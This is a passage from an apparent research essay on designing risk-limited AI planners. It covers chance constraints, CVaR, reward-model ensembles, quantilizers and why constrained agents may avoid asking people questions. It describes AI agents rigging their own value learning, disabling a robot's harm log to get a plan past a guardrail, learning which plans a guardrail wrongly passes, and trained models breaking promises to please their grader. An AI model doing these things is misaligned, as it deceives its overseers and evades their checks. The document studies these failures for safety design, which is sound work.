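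The same thing can happen with candidate utility functions. Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide among three projects. Candidate A values only the first project, B only the second and C only the third, with probabilities 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. Each scores its project by the natural logarithm of the hours spent. An agent that maximises expected utility spends 9 hours on the first project, 0.6 on the second and 0.4 on the third. A nested chance constraint with ε = 0.05 and a threshold of 0, which corresponds to one hour, allows C to fall below the threshold but not B. The agent therefore spends one hour on the second project and divides the other nine between the first and third. The third project now gets 0.38 hours, so the safety constraint has made C's result slightly worse.

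Basak and Shapiro propose instead capping the average shortfall below the floor, weighted by market prices. The investor then partly insures against the worst states, has more wealth in them than an unconstrained investor would, and never holds more shares than that investor. In the ten-hour example, the average shortfall without a constraint is 0.067. Capping it at 0.027 raises the time spent on the second project to 0.9 hours and on the third to 0.6.

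In many of their scenarios, losses in the worst states are two to ten times as large under the probability constraint as under the shortfall cap, but only 1% to 10% larger than with no constraint. Most of the difference therefore comes from the shortfall cap reducing losses, and little of it from the probability constraint increasing them. The problem is also milder if prices can jump. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* finds that constrained investors then move closer to insuring against everything, although those who underestimate the jumps fail to meet the constraint.

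A floor on expected shortfall, or CVaR, also limits severity, but the agent can still rearrange losses within the tail. At ε = 0.05, a plan that scores −1000 with probability 0.001 and 0 in the rest of the tail has a CVaR of −20, so it meets the floor used in the running example. A designer who finds this unacceptable needs a further limit on extreme losses, such as a severe tier.

### Searching until something passes

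The earlier rule that 59 trials without a failure are enough for a 5% limit applies only to a plan that the agent chose before drawing the sample. Suppose the agent tests 1,000 plans, each on its own sample of 59 utility functions, and each has a true failure probability of 0.10. Each plan passes with probability 0.9⁵⁹, or about 0.002, so on average two pass. The agent has an 86% chance of finding at least one plan that passes, and it will then adopt such a plan as safe.

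Larger samples solve this problem, and the required size grows slowly with the number of plans. To be 95% confident that no plan with a failure probability above 5% passes, the agent needs 194 samples per plan for 1,000 plans and 328 for a million. The number of plans has to include every plan the search could have reached, which is why the scenario approach needs so many samples for plans with many variables. The agent could also retest the winning plan on a fresh sample, which a plan with a true failure probability of 0.10 would pass only 0.2% of the time. But if the agent resumes searching whenever a retest fails, the retests become part of the search, and an unsafe plan can eventually pass by chance.

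The same selection effect inflates estimates of value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their illustration, which *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. With 1,000 such options, it would be about 3.2. The disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart, which still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulated figures.

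*The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that their remedy is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which makes the correction already described for uncertain estimates. If the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the agent should halve each estimate's distance from the average for similar options. When all the estimates are equally reliable, this doesn't change the ranking, but fewer plans will meet a constraint with a fixed threshold. Ruan and colleagues give the same bias as a reason to plan for the worst expected reward over a set of nearby distributions.

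### Errors that reward models share

More samples from a posterior don't help if the posterior is wrong. Developers who rely on an ensemble of reward models hope that a bad answer that scores well on one model will score poorly on the others. Afrin and Shihab (2026) analyse how well this works when a system generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score, in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*.

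Suppose there are J reward models whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The error in their average score then has variance

v = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, v is 0.55σ², which is what 1.8 independent models would give. At this correlation, adding more models can never reduce v below 0.5σ², the value for two independent models.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the winning answer's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, apart from any bias shared by every answer to the question. They assume that the errors' tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. For 1,000 answers and the ten correlated models, the bound is 2.8σ, compared with 1.2σ if the errors were independent. Going from 10 answers to 1,000 raises the bound by only 73%. But if the system uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, the bound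 holds only if the errors' tails remain no heavier given everything the search has already found. A search that keeps returning to a weakness it has found breaks that condition.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar point about reward models in general, which can predict people's existing judgements well and still be unreliable for the unusual outputs that optimisation selects.

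Disagreement between the models reveals only the errors they don't share. Suppose every flattering answer were 5 points worse than we thought, and every model overrated flattery by 5 points more than we thought. The scores would be the same, so nobody could detect the difference from the scores alone. The cautious rules can't detect it either, because adding 5 points to an answer's score under every model adds 5 to its mean, its minimum and its CVaR. It also adds 5 to the result of the entropic formula that Hahami and colleagues use to unify the common ways of combining an ensemble.

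Cautious rules do help with errors that only some models make. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes how a system that maximises the ensemble's average score quickly finds answers that some of the models score too highly, and a rule that penalises disagreement would lower those answers' scores. But the paper's main argument is that conservative training on existing data makes reward hacking worse once the system starts learning online, so pessimism at one stage doesn't guarantee safety at the next.

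Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Afrin and Shihab, found that ensembles work better when their members already differ before reward-model training, but that some failures were still common to every member. Finding these failures requires evidence from outside the ensemble. A single stronger judge isn't enough, because its own mistakes look exactly like errors shared by all the models it is checking. Afrin and Shihab prove that two outside checks with independent errors solve this problem, and suggest combining an exact verifier with a separate judge. This is practical for mathematics or code, but questions about what a person values usually have no exact verifier, and two human reviewers may well have the same blind spots.

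### Splitting a plan into steps

Plans A and B from the discussion of convexity each fail with probability 0.04, A under H1 and B under H2. Each scores −10 when it fails and 2 otherwise. Suppose the agent can do both and their scores add. The total is −8 under either H1 or H2, so the pair fails with probability 0.08. A 5% constraint forbids the pair, but an agent that submits A and B separately gets both approved.

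The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith used this kind of case in 2006 to attack moral theories that forbid an act absolutely but permit a small enough risk of it. In their example, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two skiers are each about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each one only by shooting him. Your moral theory permits killing a deliberate attacker but never an innocent person. Suppose each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent and the permitted risk is 5%. The theory permits each shooting on its own but forbids the two together, because the probability of killing at least one innocent person is then 7.8%.

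A defender of thresholds could reply that the threshold applies only to individual acts. Jackson and Smith then suppose that you are a good enough shot to kill both skiers with one bullet. That single act would carry a 7.8% risk, so the theory would forbid it but permit killing them with two separate bullets.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply that the limit should apply to each person who might be wronged, and neither skier faces a risk above 5%. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, objects that several small risks to the same person raise the problem again. He also describes a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one person who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent or by firing a nuclear missile at one of ten cities chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. If the limit is 10% per person, the soldier must choose the missile.

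Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defends judging each simple choice separately. On this view, you may shoot both skiers, even with one bullet, as long as you could have shot either one alone, because you are making two choices. If you can only shoot both or neither, shooting both is a single choice, and it is forbidden. Tarsney accepts that this is very counterintuitive. He also points out that if it is permissible to take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, it seems permissible to take 1,000 such risks independently, which makes at least one such death 99.996% likely.

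Judging simple choices separately may be the best option for someone who believes in absolute prohibitions, but it would be a bad rule for an AI system, because a planner can divide almost any project into steps small enough to pass one at a time.

### Risk budgets

The alternative is a risk budget, which limits the failure probability of the whole plan and counts each step's risk against that limit. Huemer rejects this. Even if courts convicted defendants only when the probability of innocence was below a thousandth of the permitted risk, they would almost certainly punish someone innocent over millions of trials, so a budget covering all trials would forbid the court system. Another difficulty is deciding whose acts to count. If each juror has a separate budget, the standard of proof depends on how many earlier trials the jurors have sat on. Tarsney similarly finds it implausible that one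 person may take a risk that another may not, merely because the second has already used up a "moral risk budget".

Permissions that depend on history are less troubling for a machine. Nobody objects if a delivery drone may detour in the morning but not in the evening, when its battery is low. Huemer's example of the courts is still a difficulty, because any fixed limit on the probability of ever failing will eventually stop a useful system from doing anything. A designer can instead set a risk budget for each plan or period and allow more risk where the benefits are larger. Another option is to replace the limit with a fixed penalty for each failure, like Arzac's. Huemer prefers this kind of rule, which weighs a possible violation in proportion to its probability, so the agent gains nothing by splitting the plan.

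A budget also has to account for which candidates the steps fail under. As with joint constraints, the probabilities of failing under different candidates add up, because only one candidate can be right. Steps that fail under the same candidate count only once. With a budget of 0.05, plan A uses up 0.04 by disregarding H1. The agent then can't adopt plan B without exceeding the budget, but it can take any number of further steps that fail only under H1.

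This accounting is correct for a chance constraint, but it gives the agent an incentive to concentrate harm under a candidate utility function it has already disregarded. Suppose each of ten tasks scores 10, except under U3, where it scores −100. The probability of a negative total is 0.03 whether the agent does one task or all ten. The CVaR at ε = 0.05 is −56 for one task and −560 for ten, so a CVaR floor on the total would at some point stop the agent from adding tasks.

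The threshold should also apply to the total score. If a step counts as a failure only when it scores below −5, an agent can take 100 steps that each score −4 under U2, with no recorded failure and a total of −400. The risk budget must also carry over when the agent makes a new plan. An agent that gets a new 5% allowance each day, and uses all of it on independent risks, is more likely than not to have failed within two weeks.

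Even a budget that covers the whole plan can let risk concentrate in a few situations. In *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) criticise the usual chance constraint for averaging over everything the agent might observe later. They instead require that, with probability at least 1 − ε, every belief the agent forms as it makes observations is safe enough.

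In the earlier example, a question might raise the probability of U3 to 0.30, and an agent that followed Bold whatever the answer stayed within a 5% limit on the total failure probability. But if a belief counts as safe only when the failure probability is at most 5%, that agent ends up with an unsafe belief one time in ten. Zhitnikov and Indelman's constraint with ε = 0.05 therefore rules out the plan, although a rule like this can also give an agent a reason not to ask the question.

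### Influencing what the agent learns

A constraint that uses the posterior gives the agent a reason to change the posterior. Suppose the probabilities of U1, U2 and U3 are 0.87, 0.07 and 0.06. A 5% limit now forbids Bold as well as Moderate, so the agent must choose Cautious, which has an expected utility of 5. If one percentage point of probability moved from U3 to U1, the limit would allow Bold, which would have an expected utility of 39.4. An agent that could cause this shift without learning anything true would gain about 34 points by its own estimate.

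In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg analysed agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. They call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of actions can change the expected result of the learning. Suppose an agent can ask either its user or a colleague of hers who always endorses U1, and its designers programmed it to treat either answer as final. If the user would endorse U3 with probability 0.06, asking the user leaves the expected probability of U3 at 0.06, while asking the colleague reduces it to zero. The agent therefore has an incentive to ask the colleague.

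An ideal Bayesian agent has no such incentive. It knows that the colleague always gives the same answer, so it learns nothing from asking. More generally, the average of its possible future posteriors equals its present one, whatever it decides to observe. Rigging therefore requires a fault in the learning process, such as a likelihood that ignores how the agent obtained the evidence. This fault is easy to introduce. The formula for inferring utilities from choices treats a person's choice as evidence of what she wants. Unless the designer models persuasion explicitly, an agent that has talked her into a choice will still treat it as that evidence.

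Armstrong and his coauthors also define a stronger condition. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the agent is learning about facts that its own actions can't change. An uninfluenceable process is never riggable. They show that an agent with a riggable process may choose a plan that is worse under every reward function it considers. One of their remedies is to define the correct reward function by what the person would have said if the agent had followed some fixed default plan. The agent can't change that answer, but it needs a good model of the person to estimate something that never happened.

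Bengio and colleagues consider tampering with the record of harm. Suppose an agent has one theory that the harm signal means harm has occurred, and another that it means only that someone has recorded harm. While the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so experience doesn't change their relative probabilities. If the recording fails, the data fit the second theory better, and the agent moves towards the wrong definition of harm.

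For example, suppose the two theories are equally probable and the first allows a 1% chance that a harmful event goes unrecorded. The agent considers disabling a household robot's log so that the robot can break things without leaving a record. This is harmful on the first theory and harmless on the second, so the average probability of harm is 50% and a 5% guardrail rejects the plan. Now suppose the log fails by accident and the robot visibly breaks a vase, but no damage is recorded. The second theory is then about 100 times as probable as the first, so the average probability of harm from disabling the log falls to about 1% and the guardrail allows the plan.

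Bengio and colleagues show that their plausible-set guardrail can keep both theories in the set until the first recording failure, with a probability that approaches 1 as α approaches zero. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt. The protection doesn't cover what happens after a failure, so the designer needs another way to detect faulty records and remove them from the data.

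### Learning to please the grader

Training can produce similar behaviour without any explicit posterior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models follow what they believe their grader (the automated process that scores their outputs) rewards when it conflicts with what users or developers want. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about the grader's preferences, then compared how the copies behaved. They used training rather than stating the preference in the prompt because a capable model might recognise the test and play along.

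Researchers tested how far a model's behavior shifts towards what its grader is said to reward. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to break a promise to a supervisor to finish its work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training on average across 14 coding tests, although the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

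None of these tests involved a numerical limit on risk, and the o3 versions lacked the safety training that released models receive. Still, the tests are good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to seek a favourable judgement for its own sake. If developers train a planner against a guardrail, the guardrail's verdict becomes part of the planner's reward, and the planner may learn which plans the guardrail wrongly passes. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. Developers can partly address it by keeping the guardrail's verdicts out of the planner's training, but the planner can still learn from seeing its plans rejected during use.

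### Quantilizers

Most of these problems get worse as the agent searches harder, so another approach is to limit the search. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantilizer. The designer specifies a base distribution over plans, such as plans a competent person might choose. The agent ranks those plans by estimated utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, with probability proportional to the base distribution.

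A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes no plan more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. In general, the expected amount of any hidden harm is at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution. Suppose one base plan in 10,000 is a disaster that the agent wrongly rates as excellent. An agent that maximises estimated utility would choose it every time, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose it at most 1% of the time. The dual form of CVaR has the same kind of limit, but the quantilizer's limit applies to the agent's own selection of plans, so it holds even for errors that every reward model shares.

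A quantilizer also limits the optimizer's curse. If all plans are equally good and the errors in their estimates are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the top tenth of estimates are too high by 1.75 on average, however many plans there are. The highest estimate, by contrast, keeps rising as the number of plans grows. Generating K answers and keeping the best (best-of-K selection) gives a related but mild form of protection when K is small, because it makes no answer more than K times as likely as it was before.

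The guarantee depends on the base distribution. To keep the failure probability below 5% with q = 0.1, the base plans must fail less than 0.5% of the time. Filtering the plans through a constraint first weakens the guarantee, because it raises the probability of every plan that passes. If only a fifth of the base plans pass, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make a plan up to 50 times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

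Splitting a plan into steps also weakens quantilization. An agent that quantilizes each of five successive steps separately, with q = 0.1, can be up to 100,000 times as likely as a competent person to carry out a particular sequence of steps. A designer should therefore quantilize over whole plans, which requires specifying how likely a competent person would be to carry out each one.

Quantilizers also give up most of the benefit of plans that are both excellent and very rare, since the agent can't favour them by more than the same factor. They don't stop the agent from rigging what it learns if people often do so themselves, for example by asking only colleagues who will agree with them. They are much better suited to familiar office work, where people have a long record of mostly harmless plans, than to tasks nobody has attempted before.

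## How a constraint changes the value of learning

An agent that is unsure what someone values can often ask. If asking takes no time or other resources and the agent maximises expected utility, asking never lowers its expected utility. I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back through Leonard Savage to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

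The proof is short. Write pᵢ for the probability of candidate i, Vᵢ(π) for the score of plan π under it, and P(k | i) for the probability of hearing answer k if candidate i is right. An agent that doesn't ask has to use the same plan whatever the answer would have been, so the best it can do is

max over π of Σₖ Σᵢ pᵢ P(k | i) Vᵢ(π).

An agent that asks can choose a plan for each answer, which gives it

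Σₖ max over π of Σᵢ pᵢ P(k | i) Vᵢ(π).

The second quantity is at least as large as the first, because the agent could still choose the same plan every time. It is strictly larger unless one plan is best after every answer.

The theorem holds on average, so a true answer can still mislead the agent in a particular case. It also assumes that the agent interprets answers correctly. Pozzi and colleagues note that someone who is overconfident in a sensor may do better without it, and an agent that overestimates a person's reliability may likewise do better without that person's answers. Within those limits, the theorem gives an agent with uncertain goals a reason to consult people, which is much of the appeal of building such an agent.

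### A question the agent would pay to avoid

A chance constraint can remove this reason. Suppose an agent has three candidate utility functions and two plans, with a threshold of 0 and ε = 0.05.

| Plan | W1 (0.50) | W2 (0.46) | W3 (0.04) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 100 | 110 | −15 | 100 |
| Fall back | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Going ahead has a 4% chance of being unacceptable, so the constraint allows it. Suppose the agent can ask a free question that reveals only whether W1 is right. If the answer is yes, that chance drops to zero and going ahead is worth 100. If the answer is no, the chance rises to 8% and going ahead is worth 0.92 × 110 − 0.08 × 15, which is also 100.

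An agent without a constraint would go ahead after either answer, so asking would not change its expected utility. A constrained agent that applies the 5% limit again after hearing the answer has to fall back half the time, which lowers its expected utility to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 5 = 52.5. It would therefore give up as much as 47.5 points to avoid finding out what the person values.

Good's proof fails here because the agent can no longer choose the same plan after every answer. The constraint allows it to go ahead at a 4% risk but not at 8%, so asking takes away an option.

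A fuller answer would do no harm. If it revealed which candidate was right, the agent would go ahead under W1 and W2 and fall back under W3, for an expected utility of 100.8. So this agent would welcome a complete answer and avoid an incomplete one, which is unfortunate because most of what people say about their values is incomplete.

Replacing the chance constraint with a floor on CVaR doesn't help. At ε = 0.05, going ahead has a CVaR of 8 before the question and −15 after the answer "no". With a floor of 0, the agent again has to fall back half the time.

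An agent slightly above the limit has the opposite incentive. Suppose its failure probability is 6%, so it has to fall back, and it can ask as many small questions as it likes. It gains from any question that might bring the probability down to 5%. Its expected future posterior equals its present one, so its chance of reaching 5% before it becomes certain of failure is 0.94/0.95, or about 99%. Unlike an agent that manipulates its posterior, this one uses only honest evidence, and in about 1% of cases it discovers that the plan would fail. But it stops asking and acts as soon as it reaches the limit, however much more the person could have told it, because another answer could raise the probability above 5% again.

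### Blau's dilemma

Operations researchers noticed the problem in the 1970s. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example of a chance-constrained problem in which

0 > EVSI > EVPI,

where EVSI is the expected value of sample information and EVPI is the expected value of perfect information. Both kinds of information make the planner worse off, and perfect information is the more harmful.

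A heating-oil supplier can face the same ordering. Suppose capacity costs $1 a barrel, demand is 100 barrels with probability 0.96 and 200 with probability 0.04, and the supplier must keep the probability of a shortage at or below 5%. Without a forecast, it builds capacity for 100 barrels and spends $100. With a perfect forecast, it must build for 200 barrels whenever it knows demand will be high, so it spends $104 on average. Suppose instead that a forecast identifies half of the high-demand seasons and never raises a false alarm. If it predicts normal demand, capacity for 100 barrels leaves only about a 2% chance of a shortage, so the supplier builds for 200 barrels only after a warning and spends $102 on average. The partial forecast is therefore worth −$2 and the perfect one −$4.

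The extra money reduces shortages from 4% of seasons to 2% with the partial forecast and to none with the perfect one. But the supplier's objective counts only the cost of capacity, so reducing shortages below the limit has no value in the calculation.

Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, separated the ranking of the two values from the fact that both are negative, treating these as two parts of the dilemma. They also complained that Blau drew broad contrasts between Bayesian and classical statistics that were "only adumbrated rather than developed in detail".

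A decade later, Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, took a Bayesian approach. The planner knows the general form of the probability distribution but not its parameters, and can observe a random sample before deciding. Jagannathan derived the value of the sample for models with recourse, in which the planner pays to make up a shortage. Adding a utility function to chance-constrained models gave similar results, and the sample's value was no longer negative.

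LaValle's *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987) objected that the new utility-maximisation problem was not equivalent to the chance-constrained problem it replaced, so the new problem's normal behaviour didn't refute examples such as Blau's. It also claimed that the utility function had to be linear in one of its arguments. Jagannathan's *Response* offered a counterexample to show that this claim rested on an incorrectly stated result. Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) then re-examined the exchange and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

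LaValle's main point seems right whether or not the claim about linearity holds. If an agent loses a fixed amount of utility for each percentage point of failure probability, its losses can be averaged over the possible answers and Good's proof applies. But this is a penalty rather than a limit, and Arzac had already shown that no expected-utility function can reproduce a fixed limit. A function that drops sharply when the failure probability passes 5% would reproduce the limit, but its value would depend on what the agent believes as well as on what happens, and Good's proof doesn't cover such functions.

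### Inspections that owners would rather not have

Pozzi and colleagues call a rule that restricts actions according to someone's beliefs an epistemic constraint. If a rule instead forbids an action in certain states of the world, the planner can treat each forbidden combination of action and state as an infinite loss, and Good's proof still holds. An epistemic constraint forbids an action at certain probabilities, and it can't be expressed as a loss in this way.

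In one example, an owner would repair a structure when its failure probability reached one third, but the law requires repair at 0.10. An inspection gives a reading that averages 1 if the structure is sound and 2 if it is damaged, with a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose the failure probability is just below 0.10. A failure would cost the owner three times as much as a repair, so doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.30 times the repair cost. An inspection has about a 35% chance of giving a reading above 1.5, which would push the failure probability over the legal limit and force a repair. Inspecting raises the owner's expected cost to about 0.44 times the repair cost, so the owner would pay up to 14% of the repair cost to avoid the inspection. For society, which loses ten times the repair cost in a failure, the same inspection would be worth about a third of the repair cost.

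When the probability is just above 0.10, the owner has to pay for a repair unless an inspection lowers it. She would then pay up to 56% of the repair cost for the inspection, far more than the inspection is worth to society.

The effect is stranger when the inspection will move the failure probability only very slightly, with equal chances of up or down. An owner just below the limit would then face a forced repair half the time, which raises her expected cost from 0.30 to 0.65 repairs. She would pay up to 35% of the repair cost to avoid the inspection. If she were just above the limit, she would pay the same amount to have it. Without a constraint, information that barely changes beliefs is worth almost nothing. If the legal limit were close to zero, these payments could approach the full cost of a repair in some cases.

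Pozzi and colleagues mention an environmental clean-up project that took few field samples, to minimise the chance of contradicting a computer model that had predicted success. They also point out that the law usually punishes recklessness (knowingly running a risk) more severely than negligence. This gives people a reason not to find out whether they are running a risk. An assistant with a limit on its failure probability has much the same reason not to check whether its user would object to a plan.

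### Fixing the limit before the agent learns

Charnes and colleagues' distinction between total and conditional probabilities suggests a remedy. The 5% limit could apply to the total failure probability, calculated before the agent asks. If the agent goes ahead after either answer, this total is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04, which is within the limit. Asking then leaves the agent's expected utility at 100.

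Asking a free question never removes an option, because a plan that ignores the answer has the same total failure probability as it would without the question. *Decision Programming for Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019) shows how to write a constraint on this total. A strategy specifies a response to everything the agent might observe, so it determines the probability of each complete path of events and decisions. The constraint is a linear inequality on the summed probabilities of the paths that reach the target.

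The drawback is that the agent may go ahead after the answer "no", even though the failure probability is then 8%. The person who gave that answer could reasonably complain that the answer made the plan too risky by the designer's own standard and the agent went ahead anyway. The heating-oil supplier is a worse case. With a perfect forecast and a limit on the total probability, it would build for 100 barrels every season, even when it knew that its customers would need 200. It would knowingly leave them short in 4% of seasons and still comply with the limit.

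A limit that the agent reapplies after learning has the opposite strengths. Every act is within the limit when the agent performs it, but the agent has a reason not to ask questions. A compromise is to use two limits, such as 5% on the total probability and a looser 20% on the probability after each answer. In the example, the agent could then ask and go ahead at 8%, but not after an answer that raised the failure probability to 30%. It would still want to avoid questions that might produce such an answer. Answers that break the looser limit are less common, though, because a probability that starts at 4% can end up above 20% at most a fifth of the time, but above 5% as much as 80% of the time.

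A total limit also requires the agent to keep to its original strategy. Decision theorists distinguish sophisticated choice, in which someone predicts what they will later prefer and plans around it, from resolute choice, in which they adopt a plan and stick to it. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) observes that resolute choice restores the rule that free evidence is always worth having, though "somewhat trivially". Designers can probably make a machine resolute more easily than people can make themselves resolute. But an agent that recalculates its whole plan from its latest posterior, as many planners do, is not resolute.

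The designer also has to choose which point counts as "before learning", since any posterior already reflects earlier evidence. Suppose an assistant's limit applies to its probabilities before it has met any users. It then learns that a tenth of them each have a 40% chance of finding its plan unacceptable, while the others have none. The average across users is still 4%, so the limit allows the plan for everyone. Recalculating at the start of each user's task seems better, because the limit would then block the plan for the users with a 40% chance, and the agent would still be free to ask questions during the task.

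### CVaR and time consistency

An agent that maximises CVaR faces the same difficulty even without a hard limit, because CVaR is not time consistent. According to *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures* (2015), if two plans are identical until some later date and one is sure to look riskier at that date, a time-consistent measure also rates that plan as riskier now.

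The earlier plans X and Y violate this condition. X scores 30, 0 and −99 under candidates A, B and C, which have probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, while Y scores 10, 10 and −100. At ε = 0.10, the agent prefers Y, which has a CVaR of −45 compared with −49.5 for X. But once it learns whether C is right, it will prefer X, whatever the answer. Asking therefore leads it to choose X, which is 4.5 points worse by its present standard, even if the answer is free.

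*Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) calls using a single risk measure at every stage "eminently sensible" but shows that it easily leads to reversals like this one. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) describes two alternatives.

The first is precommitment, in which the agent judges everything by its CVaR at the start and adjusts the tail fraction as it learns. In the example, the worst tenth consists of C's 5% probability and another 5% from the other candidates. If the agent learns that C is right, its tail fraction rises to 100%, so it maximizes plain expected utility and chooses X. If it learns that C is wrong, the fraction falls to 0.05/0.95, or about 5%, and it chooses Y. This strategy has a CVaR of −44.5 at the start, so the question is now worth half a point. But the agent drops all its extra caution after the bad news that C is right. A limit on the total failure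 probability has the same drawback.

The second alternative is a nested dynamic risk measure. The agent works backwards, calculating the CVaR after each possible answer and then taking the CVaR of those results. This nesting is over time, separate from nested application. The method is time consistent by construction, so the agent will want to carry out the strategy it chose.

The table compares how several agents value the two questions. The first column uses the choice between going ahead and falling back, and the second uses X and Y. No agent randomises.

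| How the agent evaluates its choices | Is W1 right? (ε = 0.05) | Is C right? (ε = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't ask | 8 | −45 |
| Asks, with precommitment | 8 | −44.5 |
| Asks, then reapplies CVaR, judged from the start | 5 | −49.5 |
| Asks, with CVaR nested over time | 5 | −42.4 |
| Asks, and averages the later CVaRs | 52.5 | 8.6 |

Nesting over time makes the first question harmful and the second one helpful. Time consistency therefore ensures that the agent won't change its mind, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will want to learn.

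The method in the last row never penalises asking a question. *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* (2026) proves that the CVaR of a fixed action is a convex function of the probabilities, which implies that the average CVaR after an answer is at least the CVaR before it. However, an agent using this average also values answers it can't use. If it had already committed to Bold, its CVaR would be −592 before it learned which candidate was right and would average 61.4 afterwards, even though its action and results would be the same.

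A floor on CVaR has a related fault. *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2016) describes one form of consistency in which a plan that will be acceptable whatever the agent learns is already acceptable today. Value at risk has this property, but CVaR doesn't. Suppose the agent can ask a question with two equally likely answers. After one answer, the plan would score −20 for certain. After the other, it would score −200 with probability 0.005 and 0 otherwise. At ε = 0.05, the plan has a CVaR of −20 after either answer but −29 beforehand. A floor of −20 therefore rules out the plan at first, but the agent can get permission just by asking, whatever the answer.

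Choosing a better measure for each stage won't solve this. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) notes that, among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of results, only the expectation and the worst case can be broken into stages that reproduce the original measure. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* finds that the different ways of applying CVaR over time agree when ε is 1 and as it approaches zero. The difficulty arises at every level of caution between these extremes, where designers would normally set ε.

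Buchak's theory has the same problem. Campbell-Moore and Salow cite Peter Wakker's 1988 result that, assuming sophisticated choice, any theory violating the sure-thing principle will sometimes recommend refusing free evidence. In their version of Allais's case, someone with one of 100 lottery tickets can take $1,000 for certain or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth about $990, so she takes the certain $1,000. If she learned that her ticket was among the first 11, she would switch to the gamble. Both options pay $1,000 on the other tickets, so finding out would give her the same payoffs as choosing the gamble now, and she prefers not to find out.

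Buchak had suggested that refusing evidence might be practically rational but still bad for the person's knowledge. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that if her kind of risk avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even when the only aim is to have accurate beliefs. They leave open whether to accept this conclusion or reject that kind of risk avoidance. For an assistant whose main task is to learn what someone wants, the conclusion seems a strong reason to reject it.

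Free information can also harm agents that guard against a faulty posterior by considering a set of probability distributions. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to such imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories for them, though the result depends on how the agent handles a sequence of choices. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds that free information can lower the worst-case expected value if the agent has to act on it, but not if the agent may adopt a policy of ignoring it.

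### Prices, required questions and rewards

If the agent is penalized for failures instead of constrained, asking no longer makes it worse off. Suppose the agent in the main example loses a further 1,500 points for each failure. Going ahead without asking is then worth 100 − 0.04 × 1,500 = 40. After the answer "no", going ahead is worth 100 − 0.08 × 1,500 = −20, so the agent falls back. Asking is therefore worth 52.5, a gain of 12.5. The agent prefers to ask, and then acts as the constrained agent did after asking.

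Asking has value at any penalty between about 1,190 and 2,375 points, not only at the one used here. Going ahead at 4% is right only if the penalty is below 2,375, and falling back at 8% is right only if it is above about 1,190. So if the designer was right to allow the plan at 4% and forbid it at 8%, the penalty is in that range and the agent should ask. It avoids the question only because its objective leaves out the reason for the limit.

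Models with recourse have the same advantage, because they count the cost of shortages instead of limiting their probability. *Dynamic Carbon Intensity Indicator (CII) Management in Stochastic Tramp Shipping Market* (2025), a paper on planning cargo ship voyages, reproduces the standard proof that perfect information can't have a negative expected value in such a model. This is a better argument against chance constraints than the lack of care that Hogan and colleagues found in published applications.

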